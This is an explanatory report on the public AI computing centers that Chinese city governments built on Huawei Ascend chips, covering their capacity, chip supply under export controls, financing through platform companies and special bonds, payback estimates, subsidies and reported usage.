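# Huawei Ascend AI Computing Centers Funded by Chinese City Governments

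## What are the city AI computing centers, and how large are they?

An AI computing center (人工智能计算中心) is a public facility through which a Chinese city or district supplies AI computing to local companies, universities and government agencies. From 2021, several cities opened centers built on Ascend, a family of AI chips designed by the Chinese technology company Huawei. Wuhan's opened in May 2021, and Xi'an, Chengdu, Hangzhou, Beijing, Tianjin and others followed within two years. Each center started with 40 to 400 petaflops. A petaflops, which Chinese sources shorten to "P", is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. The figures are normally theoretical peaks at 16-bit precision (FP16), a number format common in AI training.

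The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's draft *Standards for Construction of Artificial Intelligence Computing Center* defines an AI computing center as a data center for AI applications that offers computing power, the development and training of large models, and unified monitoring and operation. That definition would cover almost any AI data center, regardless of its owner or chips, and the general Chinese term for all of them is intelligent computing center (智算中心). The city centers that run on Ascend chips are a subset with local government backing and a public purpose. In China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023), Chen Bin, who manages operations at the Wuhan center, compared such centers to power plants because a small company can buy computing power as it buys electricity, without owning the equipment that produces it.

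AI computing centers are different from supercomputing centers, and Wuhan has one of each, side by side. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the AI center serves companies, organizations and researchers, while the supercomputing center mainly serves fields such as aerospace, genome sequencing and national defense. The machines also differ, because physical simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, whereas neural networks tolerate 16 bits or fewer, which lets AI chips give up precision for speed.

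Other AI computing centers are commercial. The AI company SenseTime operates a 5.6-billion-yuan data center in Shanghai, described in Lin-gang Special Area's *SenseTime launches supercomputing center in Lin-gang*. Telecom operators and Huawei also run large sites. Some big public-facing installations use hardware from Huawei's rivals. In Zhengzhou, the server maker Sugon switched on a cluster of 60,000 AI processors for scientific work, as reported in China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

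### Origins in national policy and in Shenzhen

In 2020, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning ministry, first counted intelligent computing centers as computing infrastructure. This made AI facilities part of "new infrastructure", the government's label for investment in digital networks and computing. Local governments and companies then began building them, according to *人工智能基础设施发展态势报告 (2021 年)* (2022), a survey by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

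The science ministry was meanwhile naming cities as national pilot zones for AI, and local promoters used the zones to compare their cities. China Daily's *Wuhan AI Computing Center leads China's computing development* (2021) put Wuhan ahead of 13 such zones for how quickly it had built and opened its center. The industry ministry separately named eight zones for AI applications. Seven of them contain cities that later planned or opened an Ascend center: Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenzhen and the joint zone of Jinan and Qingdao. The exception is Shanghai, where CAICT noted that SenseTime, Tencent and Alibaba were building their own large centers. The overlap may only reflect that both the zones and the Ascend centers tend to be in big, rich cities.

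The technical model for these centers came from Shenzhen, where Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a local research institute, were installing an AI computing platform called Cloud Brain II in an industrial park in September 2020. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported a plan to join four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters and reach 1,000 petaflops. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides by the laboratory's Gao Wen, lists 4,096 AI processors in the finished machine at 256 teraflops each (a teraflops is a thousandth of a petaflops), which comes to about 1,050 petaflops. The laboratory used the machine to train PanGu, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters.

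Cloud Brain II was also the model for how the city centers are organized. CAICT described it as the base of Shenzhen's AI computing center, with four services: public computing, research and training of specialists, incubation of applications, and the gathering of an AI industry around the site. Huawei sells the same arrangement to cities as "one center, four platforms", and the centers in Xi'an and Hangzhou announced it in nearly the same words. Cloud Brain II was a national research machine, however, and no city center in the table below opened with even half its capacity.

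### Wuhan, the first city to follow

Construction of the AI computing center in Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone began in January 2021. The center opened on 31 May with 100 petaflops, according to Synced's *Huawei's AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation*, and work on the supercomputing center started the same day. Synced called the AI computing center China's first public AI computing infrastructure, which is true only if Cloud Brain II is excluded.

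Huawei, which supplied the center, says it took under 120 days to build, half the usual time, and has a power usage effectiveness of 1.25. This is the ratio of all the electricity a data center draws to the part that reaches its computers, so at 1.25, cooling and other overheads use a quarter as much electricity as the computers do.

In *华为昇腾*, a report on the Ascend business for Minsheng Securities, the analysts 吕 and 郭 (2023) write that the center finished expanding to 200 petaflops on 7 February 2022. Hannas and colleagues, citing the Hubei provincial government, put its capacity at 400 petaflops in September 2024. The first doubling therefore took about eight months, and the second took up to two and a half years.

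### From chip to building

The centers' basic component is the Ascend 910, a chip for training AI models that Huawei released in 2019. It comes in several speeds. Gao gives 256 teraflops at FP16 for the chips in Cloud Brain II, while the eight-chip servers that 吕 and 郭 list work out to between 220 and 320 teraflops per chip.

Those servers pair the eight Ascends with four Kunpeng 920s, Huawei's general-purpose processors. One Atlas 900 cabinet holds 64 Ascends, as many as eight servers. It reaches about 20 petaflops at the fastest grade and draws about 46 kilowatts. A full Atlas 900 cluster links many cabinets and delivers 256 to 1,024 petaflops. At about 20 petaflops per cabinet, the computing hardware for Wuhan's first 100 petaflops would fill about five cabinets. The rest of the building holds storage, networking, power and cooling.

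Hangzhou's center opened with 40 petaflops, which takes about 156 chips at 256 teraflops each. *杭州人工智能计算中心上线* (钱, 2022) reported that the center used an Atlas 900 cluster of "thousands" of AI processors, but that number describes the product line at full size and almost certainly not the cluster in Hangzhou.

Peak speed does not fully predict how the hardware performs. In June 2021 results from MLPerf, an industry speed test, 1,024 Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 minutes for 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The A100 has about 22 percent more peak speed but finished only about 11 percent sooner. This result may not carry over to the varied programs that a city's customers run, because ResNet-50 is a small, familiar network that engineers can tune for at length.

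Huawei speeds up construction by building the data centers from prefabricated modules. A factory assembles the modules with power supply, batteries and cooling while workers prepare the site, and crews then stack them. In Chengdu, this cut construction time by more than half compared with conventional methods, according to a promotional article in CIO World Asia. Li's *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center* reports that Tianjin's center consists of 41 modular computer rooms.

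The hardware runs Huawei's own software. CANN translates neural network operations into instructions for the chip, as CUDA does for Nvidia chips, and includes a library of more than 1,400 ready-made operations. MindSpore, which Huawei released as open source in 2020, is a framework for writing and training models, comparable to PyTorch and TensorFlow. A city can buy the whole stack, a version with Huawei's cloud software for model development, or a lighter package with a simple web interface.

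The software matters because most AI programs are first written for Nvidia chips and must be ported to run on Ascend. 吕 and 郭 cite a 90 percent success rate for porting models to CANN 6.0, but this figure does not measure how fast the ported models run. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI still considered CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and expected Ascend chips to lose more of their theoretical performance in use than Nvidia chips.

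### Export controls and the supply of chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactured the original Ascend 910. In May 2020 the US government extended its export rules to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Every city center in the table below opened after that, so their chips had to come from stock TSMC had already delivered, from the leading Chinese foundry SMIC, or through indirect channels. The opening announcements for Wuhan, Xi'an, Hangzhou and Tianjin give each center's capacity in petaflops but not its chip version, so the mix of chips in any one center is uncertain.

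Huawei kept using foreign parts after the cutoff. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, the leading Ascend chip of 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI also says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts. The 950, the 2026 generation, depends much more on SMIC. Huawei shrank the chip's two main dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters each, probably because SMIC's process is less mature and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds an AI chip, is now the tighter limit, and one version of the 950 doesn't use it.

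When a city expands its center, the new chips may be very different from those in the first phase, with different memory and number formats. Ascend hardware also remains well behind the most advanced chips. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

### The centers city by city

吕 and 郭 compiled the fullest list of Ascend centers in September 2023 from government, company and press pages. It names about twenty centers but lists Xi'an's twice, once under the city's name and once under its formal name, the Future AI Computing Center. CRI Online's *Most Powerful AI Computing Center in West China Unveiled* (2021) and a China Daily report on Beijing add information about public partners. The table separates capacity that sources describe as in place from capacity they describe as planned. A dash means the sources give no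 information.

| Center | Opened | First phase | Later, installed | Later, planned | Public partner or host | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 31 May 2021 | 100P | 200P (Feb 2022); 400P (Sept 2024) | — | East Lake High-tech Development Zone | Synced; 吕 and 郭; Hannas and colleagues |
| Xi'an | 9 Sept 2021 | 300P | — | 1,000P by 2025 | Future Industrial City, Yanta District | CRI Online; 吕 and 郭 |
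| Zhongyuan (Henan) | 21 Oct 2021 | 100P | — | 300P | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Chengdu | 10 May 2022 | 300P | — | — | Chengdu Hi-Tech Zone | 吕 and 郭; CIO World Asia |
| Hangzhou | 20 May 2022 | 40P | — | 100P or 140P | — | 钱; 吕 and 郭 |
| Guangzhou | 15 Sept 2022 (completed) | 99P | — | — | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Changsha | 4 Nov 2022 | 200P | — | 1,000P by 2025 | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Beijing | 13 Feb 2023 | 100P | — | 500P, then 1,000P | Mentougou District; ZGC Group | 吕 and 郭; China Daily |
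| Qingdao | 23 Feb 2023 | 100P | — | — | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Tianjin | 18 March 2023 | 100P | — | 300P | Hebei District | Li; 吕 and 郭 |
| Chongqing | 14 May 2023 | 400P | — | — | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Nanjing | Basic construction done May 2022 | 40P (planned) | — | — | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Shenyang | Construction began Oct 2021 | 100P (planned) | — | 400P | — | 吕 and 郭 |
| Dalian | Under construction Sept 2023 | 100P (planned) | — | 300P | — | 吕 and 郭 |

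Nanjing probably has two centers, and the table includes only the later one, which is the Ascend center. CAICT counted a center in the city as already built in January 2022, four months before the Ascend center finished basic construction. Shenyang also has more than one AI center, and the table lists the Ascend project. The server maker Digital China has signed an agreement to help run an Ascend innovation center in Shenyang.

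By September 2023, the eleven centers with an opening or completion date had about 1,940 petaflops in total, counting Wuhan at 200. Six of them had announced plans to expand from a combined 840 petaflops to at least 3,700. Press reports can blur installed and planned capacity, and Beijing's figures are the most confusing. Its first phase was 100 petaflops and its goals were 500 and 1,000, but China Daily also gave a "projected" 248, which matches none of these.

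Smaller centers kept appearing after 2023. In Heilongjiang, in the far northeast, the supplier Shenzhou Kuntai equipped one with 60 petaflops and expected another 40 petaflops by December 2024.

It is hard to say what share of China's intelligent computing centers these make up, because nobody counts the whole class consistently. CAICT found seven finished AI centers in January 2022, but its *中国算力发展指数白皮书 (2022 年)* (2022) reported nearly 20 in operation in 2021. The next edition, *中国算力发展指数白皮书 (2023 年)* (2023), reported 25 for 2022. *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024) reported that more than 250 had been built or were under construction by June 2024. These totals include all centers, regardless of owner or chip. 吕 and 郭 judged that most government-led centers used Ascend in 2023, but gave no percentage.

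### What a petaflops figure means

Converting petaflops into chips makes the sizes easier to grasp. At 256 teraflops per Ascend 910, a 300-petaflops center such as Xi'an's needs

300,000 ÷ 256 ≈ 1,170 chips.

The center would need about 1,360 Ascend 910s of the slowest grade, or about 940 of the fastest. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 989 teraflops at the same precision, so the center matches roughly 300 H100s on paper. All eleven centers together total about 7,600 Ascend 910s, equivalent to fewer than 2,000 H100s.

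The calculation works only if every figure uses the same number format, because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. Gao lists the Ascend 910 at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 512 trillion on integers, so the same 1,170 chips could be called a "300P" or a "600P" center. The gap is wider on the A100, which reaches 312 teraflops at 16 bits and 19.5 at 64 bits. The Ascend 950 adds a 4-bit format in which one chip delivers 2 petaflops, so a city using that format could report a 300-petaflop expansion from 150 chips.

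Adding 16-bit AI capacity to 64-bit high-performance computing capacity gives a total that no machine can reach on any task. Xi'an's center has 300 petaflops for AI and a separate high-performance computing section, which CRI Online put at 80 petaflops and 吕 and 郭 put at 8. A combined total of 380 or 308 petaflops would misdescribe the center, because scientific users cannot run 64-bit simulations on the 16-bit capacity.

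National totals are also inconsistent. For 2022, CAICT put all of China's computing infrastructure at 180 exaflops (an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops), while the market research firm IDC projected 268 exaflops for AI computing alone. The two must be using different counting rules, so a city's share of "national computing power" depends heavily on which total is used.

Even allowing generously for such differences, the city centers are small by 2026 standards. A single Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 newer Ascend chips and provides 300 petaflops, according to Gizmochina (2025), as much as the first phase of the Xi'an or Chengdu center. Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about forty times the eleven centers' combined capacity in 2023. China Mobile's center in Wuhan has a claimed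 capacity of 1,500 petaflops, compared with 400 for the city center. Beijing has a separate public AI platform, whose chips are not specified, that Beijing Daily (2025) put at 10,000 petaflops, a hundred times the first phase of the city's Ascend center. The Ascend cluster that Shenzhen activated in 2026 is on this larger scale. It added 11,000 petaflops to a 3,000-petaflops facility from the year before, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Shenzhen Launches 10,000-Card Huawei AI Cluster to Challenge Global Compute Limits*.

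## Who pays for the centers, and how do they earn money?

Most of a center's cost must be paid before it has any customers, and local governments and their companies usually pay a large part of it. A city or district commits money and often a site. A state-owned platform company, which a local government uses to raise money for public projects and hold the assets, then owns the center, alone or with private partners. Huawei and its partners supply the equipment and often help run it. Users pay for computing by the hour or month, and a subsidy sometimes covers part of the bill.

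### Owners and partners

In Xi'an, public and private partners jointly invest in and operate the center. CRI Online lists them as Huawei; Future Industrial City, a development zone in Yanta District; and Chinasoft International, an IT services company that works closely with Huawei. It does not give their stakes, which matter because Huawei can earn money from selling the equipment as well as from its share of the center. If Huawei's stake is small, it might recover its investment from the hardware order alone, leaving most of the risk with the other partners.

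The Beijing center has three founders, according to China Daily: the Mentougou District government, Huawei and ZGC Group, a state-owned company that develops the city's Zhongguancun technology district. Huawei (2022) names only itself and the Chengdu Hi-Tech Zone as partners in the Chengdu center. China Services Info credits the city of Wuhan with establishing its center in the East Lake zone and Huawei with the technology, but does not name an owner. Dalian Deta Holding, a local company, both invested in the Dalian center and operates it, according to China Services Info's *Dalian AI computing center wins national recognition* (2023).

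### How a platform company borrows

These accounts name the partners but not the source of the public money. A financing plan from the Xuchang government (2025) shows how a city can raise it. The plan is for an edge cloud center, not an Ascend center, and it rents out ordinary cloud servers and rack space. Its ownership structure, however, is typical of a platform company. The city's finance bureau wholly owns an investment group, which wholly owns the digital-economy company that builds and runs the center.

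The project costs 610 million yuan. Special bonds, which Chinese local governments issue for public projects that should earn enough to repay them, supply 384.64 million, or 63 percent. A bank loan supplies 120 million, and the company puts in the remaining 105.36 million. Most of the bond money came from 15-year bonds sold in 2024 at low interest rates, between 2.17 and 2.48 percent. The bank loan runs for ten years at about 4 percent.

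The repayment schedule would be a risky way to finance AI hardware. The company repays no principal on the new bonds for five years, then 5 percent a year for five years and 15 percent a year for the last five. Three-quarters of the principal comes due after year ten. Huawei went from the original Ascend 910 to the 950 in seven years, so a city that bought AI chips on these terms would probably still owe most of the money when the chips were obsolete.

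Xuchang's plan forecasts revenue of 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years of operation. That is about 213 million yuan a year, more than a third of the construction cost. The forecast may be too optimistic. Special bonds are only for projects with revenue to repay them, so applicants have a reason to forecast generously.

### What the centers cost

Audited construction costs and tender awards for the Ascend centers are hard to find. CRI Online gives no capital cost for Xi'an, and China Daily gives none for Beijing. The press usually reports an announced total, often from the day the partners signed their agreement, and these totals cover very different things.

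Li reports that Tianjin's Hebei District and Huawei planned to spend up to 1.27 billion yuan. *Huawei to Help Build AI Center in China’s Henan Province* (Liao, 2021) gives a planned 1.5 billion yuan for the Zhongyuan ("Central Plains") center in Xuchang, which is also meant for incubation, research and training. The City Maker's *Chengdu making strong push to foster next-gen AI technology* gives the largest total, around 10.9 billion yuan for Chengdu, and describes all of it as Huawei's investment.

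| Center | Announced total | Capacity used for comparison | Yuan per petaflops | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Up to 1.27 billion | 300P, planned | 4.2 million | Not stated | Li |
| Zhongyuan | 1.5 billion | 300P, planned | 5 million | Computing, incubation, research and training | Liao |
| Chengdu | About 10.9 billion | 300P, first phase | 36 million | Data center and three platforms, including one for urban management | The City Maker |

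Chengdu's cost per petaflops is almost nine times Tianjin's, although both centers use the same family of chips. The difference must come mostly from what each total includes. None of the three reports lists the cost of land, offices or an industrial park separately, and Zhongyuan's cost per petaflops would triple if the 1.5 billion covered only its first 100 petaflops.

Unlike these totals, the budget in Xuchang's edge cloud plan is itemized. Cloud servers, storage, software and related services account for 72 percent. The building, power and cooling account for 25 percent, and the rest goes to design, supervision, land fees and a reserve. The split could be different for an AI center because its chips cost more and need more power.

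### What users pay

The centers earn money most directly by selling computing time. Wuhan Handleray Technology, a small company in the East Lake zone, began buying time from the Wuhan center in 2022 to develop its products. A manager told China Services Info that this reduced the company's spending on computing and shortened its delivery times.

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)*, which surveyed telecom operators, local state-owned platforms and other suppliers, found that they usually quote prices by the server-month for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. They quote prices by the chip-hour for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task, and for inference, which is running a model for its users. The city centers are mostly too small to pretrain the largest models, so much of their business should come from chip-hour sales, which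 are harder to predict than a contract for a block of servers over several months.

Government agencies are also customers. In 2026, the Guangxi Information Center, an agency of the regional government, invited bids to supply its government cloud with at least 354 petaflops at FP16, plus storage and management software, for no more than 41.94 million yuan, or about 0.12 million yuan per petaflops. A smaller lot in the same tender, with 35 petaflops and more storage, had a ceiling of 15.22 million yuan, or 0.43 million per petaflops. The price per petaflops evidently depends heavily on what else is included.

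Commercial suppliers' margins also suggest that renting out computing is a difficult business. Hongjing Technology, a listed Chinese company, installs AI servers for customers and rents out computing on servers it owns or leases. Its gross margin on these services fell from 19.61 percent in 2023 to 12.55 percent in 2024 and 11.75 percent in the first half of 2025, according to a reply to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange by the accounting firm Huaxing (2025). Gross margin is calculated before deducting overheads and interest, so the profit is smaller still. A city center has less freedom than Hongjing to choose its customers, although it may borrow more cheaply.

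### Compute vouchers

A compute voucher (算力券) is a government subsidy that pays part of a user's computing bill. Xiamen, in Fujian province, has one of the more generous schemes. According to the Fujian government (2026), it covers up to 60 percent of users' computing costs, and the city also offers a voucher to companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year. Xiamen is included here to show how vouchers work. Its main center, developed by a district government and China Mobile, may not use Ascend chips, since its chips are not specified.

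Chongqing's Yuzhong District subsidizes both suppliers and users of computing power. The Yuzhong District government (2025) issued rules in June 2025 that offer companies a one-time payment of up to 2 million yuan for building computing infrastructure. Companies, universities and research institutes can also claim a subsidy for using AI computing, but only on government-approved public platforms.

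Such conditions can direct subsidized customers to a center that the same government paid to build. The voucher lowers the customer's bill, but the center still receives the money and counts it as revenue. If a center earned 40 million yuan a year and every customer had a 60 percent subsidy, 24 million yuan of that would be public money. Revenue alone is therefore weak evidence that customers would pay full price for the computing.

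### Could the Xi'an center pay for itself?

For Xi'an, CRI Online reported in 2021 that the first phase would generate average direct revenue of about 40 million yuan a year in full operation, or about $6 million at the time. Crediting all of it to the 300 petaflops of AI capacity gives

40 million ÷ 300 ≈ 0.13 million yuan per petaflops per year.

The true AI figure is probably lower, because the center's high-performance computing section can also earn money. With about 1,170 Ascend 910s, each chip would bring in some 34,000 yuan a year, or 3.9 yuan for every hour. If customers bought only half the hours, the price would have to be 7.8 yuan an hour to earn the same amount.

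The simple payback period is the capital cost divided by annual revenue after running costs. Xi'an has no published capital cost, so the nearest substitute is Tianjin's 1.27 billion yuan, also for 300 petaflops. This is a rough substitute because Tianjin's total may include things that Xi'an did not buy. With revenue of 40 million yuan a year, payback would take about 32 years, not counting running costs.

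Electricity adds relatively little to the costs. Fifteen Atlas 900 cabinets of the fastest grade would supply 300 petaflops and draw about 690 kilowatts, or about 860 with cooling and other overheads if the center were as efficient as Wuhan's. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about 4.5 million yuan, which would lengthen the payback period to about 36 years. Interest would cost much more. If the partners borrowed the whole 1.27 billion yuan at 2.17 percent, the lowest rate in the Xuchang plan, they would owe about 28 million yuan in interest in the first year. Only about 8 million would remain for staff, repairs and repayment of the loan.

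The equipment would wear out or become obsolete long before then. Suppose equipment makes up 72 percent of the cost, as in Xuchang's edge cloud center, and lasts five years. Depreciation, which spreads the equipment's cost over its useful life, would then be about 183 million yuan a year, more than four times the projected revenue. Five years of revenue would total 200 million yuan, so the center could recover its costs in that time only if it had cost much less than that to build and equip.

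Falling computing prices would make this worse. If prices fell by 20 percent a year and the center stayed equally busy, its revenue over five years would be about 134 million yuan instead of 200 million, and it would never exceed 200 million in total even if the machines ran forever. Rising prices would help, but to recover 1.27 billion yuan in five years, the center would have to charge about 25 yuan per chip-hour with every chip rented all the time, and more to cover running costs.

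The more recent Guangxi tender set a ceiling of 0.12 million yuan per petaflops. If the contract runs for one year, that price is close to Xi'an's 2021 projection, and 300 petaflops would earn about 36 million yuan a year. If it runs for three years, the same capacity would earn about 12 million yuan a year. Neither amount would pay for a center about as expensive as Tianjin's.

### "One center, four platforms"

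A city might still accept such poor direct returns because selling computing is only part of the plan. Of the four platforms in Huawei's model, only the public computing service has an obvious price. The city hopes to benefit from the other three (application incubation, the industry cluster, and research and training) through company growth, jobs and taxes, which do not appear in the center's accounts. The platforms vary by city. Chengdu has three, including one for running the city.

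In Xi'an, the partners expected the second phase to attract five to ten AI and big data companies, with annual turnover of more than 1 billion yuan. That is 25 times the center's own projected revenue, but the money would go to the companies, not the district. Value-added tax on IT services in China is normally 6 percent, and the central government takes half. On 1 billion yuan of sales, local governments would receive at most about 30 million yuan a year, and less after companies deduct the tax on their purchases. Income taxes and wages would add to the benefit. But these gains are due to the center only if the companies would not otherwise have come or grown, and some may have moved from another district.

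Public infrastructure does not have to earn back its cost directly. A city may build a road that tolls will never pay for if the road makes nearby businesses more productive. A shared computing center could help small companies that cannot afford their own servers, and training workers can benefit employers who never rent a chip. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告 (2025 年)* found that China's computing economy has significant spillovers to GDP growth. China Services Info cites unnamed experts who estimate that each yuan invested in computing generates 3 to 4 yuan of GDP.

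These claims are too broad to justify a particular center. Spending on a building and servers adds to GDP even if nobody uses them, and a national average includes the busy data centers of large internet companies. AI chips also need replacing after a few years, while roads last for decades. The argument works best for a center that local companies use and that offers them something they could not rent as cheaply elsewhere.

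### What Huawei gains

Huawei benefits whether or not the city does, because it sells the chips and software and, in some cities such as Chengdu, much of the building.

The centers also bring users to Huawei, which needs them because most AI developers learned on Nvidia's chips. When a university or company moves its programs to Ascend, its engineers learn Huawei's tools and have a reason to keep using them. Huawei and the Dalian center also launched an Ascend "ecosystem innovation center" when they signed their agreement in July 2021, according to *东北首个人工智能计算中心落户大连* (张, 2021). Some centers port software to Ascend, which can benefit other Ascend customers. The Chongqing center adapted its Ascend hardware to six versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, according to CAICT. A city that has paid for such work may find it expensive to switch to another supplier when it expands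 its center.

Huawei can also profit without signing the contract, because other manufacturers build servers around its chips. In June 2026, China Telecom ordered 40,000 servers worth $1.7 billion. Huawei did not bid, but machines with its Kunpeng processors won the largest share, according to The Next Web's *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026). The order was for general-purpose servers, not Ascend systems, but it shows that counting only the contracts Huawei wins can understate its sales.

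### The limits of local budgets

The main objection to this funding model is that many local governments can no longer afford long-term spending for indirect benefits. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, found that tighter local budgets after roughly 2021–2022 left less room for subsidies and other discretionary spending. The first Ascend centers opened in 2021, so cities had to run and expand them just as money became scarcer. The central government also wants to curb wasteful local incentives, which could include subsidies that mainly move companies from one city to another.

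DiPippo and colleagues studied industrial policy as a whole, not these centers. Their findings do not mean that every city will stop paying, and the Yuzhong and Xiamen subsidies show that some local governments were still willing to pay in 2025 and 2026. But the researchers also found that the state increasingly relies on mandates and investment, which spread the costs across companies and institutions instead of the public budget. A platform company that owns a computing center could carry costs in this way. CAICT found that AI computing facilities, especially those led by local governments and state-owned platforms, still had to deliver more value. It also described a tendency in the sector to favor building facilities over operating them.

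Moving the debt to a company does not fully protect the city. Under the Xuchang plan, the company must hand its revenue to the local finance bureau, which arranges payment to the bondholders. If the company hands over too little, finance officials can make up the difference by cutting related budget funds. The company alone is responsible for the bank loan and would have to use other income or sell assets to repay it, but the city's finance bureau ultimately owns the company.

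## How much are the centers used, and by whom?

Published usage figures for Chinese AI computing centers range from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The high figures come from individual centers, while the low ones are estimates for data centers across the country, and the figures often measure different things. Nobody has published a usage rate for the Ascend city centers as a group.

### Booking rate, utilization and MFU

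A center's booking rate is the share of its capacity under contract, whether or not customers are running anything on it. Its utilization is the share that runs users' work over a given period. Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run turns into useful arithmetic. MFU is well below 100 percent even in good systems, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In its 2025 report on AI computing facilities, CAICT found that an MFU of 40 to 50 percent counts as good.

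Suppose a 300-petaflops center keeps 80 percent of its capacity busy with training runs at 45 percent MFU. Its useful output is

300 × 0.80 × 0.45 = 108 petaflops.

If customers had contracted for the whole center, its operator could truthfully report a 100 percent booking rate even if the center ran at 36 percent of its theoretical speed.

Some people in the industry also consider booking rates misleading. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, argued in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that effective use should be the main measure. He noted that a chip can be installed and allocated to a customer without steadily completing work.

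### Reports of busy centers

Soon after it opened, Wuhan's center claimed more demand than it could serve. In September 2021 it had 100 petaflops of capacity, more than 40 users and demand for over 200 petaflops, according to China Daily. The newspaper does not explain how the center measured demand, and the figure may include work that users would not have paid full price to run. The center doubled its capacity within five months, which could mean that the shortage was real or that the expansion was already planned.

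Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang province, has the highest reported rate of sustained use. According to CAICT, the city's center has had more than 80 percent of its computing power in use since January 2023 and has run over 10,000 jobs for more than 40 organizations. That is only about ten jobs a day, so many of them must be large or long. CAICT does not name the center's chips, so it may not be an Ascend center. The center also combines AI computing with supercomputing, and CAICT does not give a separate rate for the AI part.

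China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) confirms that the center in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of western Hubei, uses Ascend chips. CAICT reports that the center's fill rate (填充率) passed 80 percent within three months of going online. The term probably means the share of capacity allotted to customers, which is closer to a booking rate than to utilization. In March 2025 the center had only 50 petaflops, 20 servers and 16 users, according to Economic Information Daily's *这座群山中的小城，数字经济何以蓬勃发展？* (2025), so 80 percent is about 16 servers. The operator planned to add 100 petaflops that year, which would lower the fill rate to about 27 percent without new bookings.

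Shenzhen's 14,000-petaflops cluster is by far the largest Ascend installation with a reported booking or utilization rate. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports that the cluster's 11,000-petaflops second phase, which uses Ascend 910C chips, started in March 2026. According to Digital Today, the first phase was fully booked, about 50 institutions had signed contracts for the second, and overall bookings stood at 92 percent. DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026) calls the same 92 percent a "utilization rate", but most of the capacity had just started running and had almost no record of use.

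If the first phase of the Shenzhen center was full, the second was about 90 percent booked, and its customers had reserved an average of nearly 200 petaflops each, as much as the whole Wuhan center had in 2022. These bookings show strong demand for large blocks of recent Ascend chips, which few of the older city centers can offer.

DIGITIMES also gives a "training linearity" of 93 percent for Shenzhen's first phase. Linearity measures how well a cluster keeps its speed per chip as it grows. Unlike model FLOPs utilization (MFU), it can be high even if every chip runs far below its theoretical speed.

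All of these figures probably come from operators or local governments, which have more reason to publicize full centers than empty ones.

### Reports of idle capacity

CAICT is less positive about the sector as a whole. It found that use varies widely between facilities, though it gave no average, and it called for centers led by state-owned platforms to deliver more value. CAICT is unlikely to be exaggerating the problem, because it is affiliated with the industry ministry, which promotes computing infrastructure.

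A common estimate is that data centers in China run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Reuters attributed this to four unnamed sources in a July 2025 story carried by Malay Mail (2025). The story is mainly about centers with local government backing, but it covers data centers throughout China with Nvidia, Ascend and other chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives the same range as the low end for some data centers in western China. If the range applies only to that region, the emptiest in the sector, a center in Wuhan or Hangzhou could be much busier.

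By a bleaker estimate, up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites MIT Technology Review for this figure, which in turn came from Chinese news outlets. The estimate covers new capacity of every kind, and new centers need time to find customers. It may also come from the same source as the Reuters figure, since 80 percent unused means 20 percent used.

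Pan's *Tech war* cites an even lower figure, under 5 percent, from a report by the State Information Center, a government research body. That figure measures the use of ordinary processors in privately held servers, not AI chips.

Even an accurate national average for utilization would reveal little about the Ascend centers, because they are too small a share of the total to change it noticeably. The eleven finished centers had a combined capacity in 2023 equal to a quarter of one percent of the 788 exaflops of AI capacity that CAICT counted nationwide in June 2025.

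### Who uses the centers

The centers publish user numbers more readily than rates of use.

| Center | Date | Users | Reported products | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Sept 2021 | More than 40 research institutes and companies | — | China Daily |
| Wuhan | March 2023 | 270 users | — | Hannas and colleagues |
| Wuhan | Sept 2024 | 300 companies | More than 200 "solutions" | Hannas and colleagues |
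| Wuhan | Nov 2025 | More than 400 companies | More than 300 "solutions" | CAICT |
| Hangzhou | Nov 2025 | More than 500 local universities and companies | More than 30 industry models; more than 200 applications | CAICT |
| Dalian | Nov 2025 | 174 research teams and 55 companies | 5 industry models; more than 150 "solutions" | CAICT |

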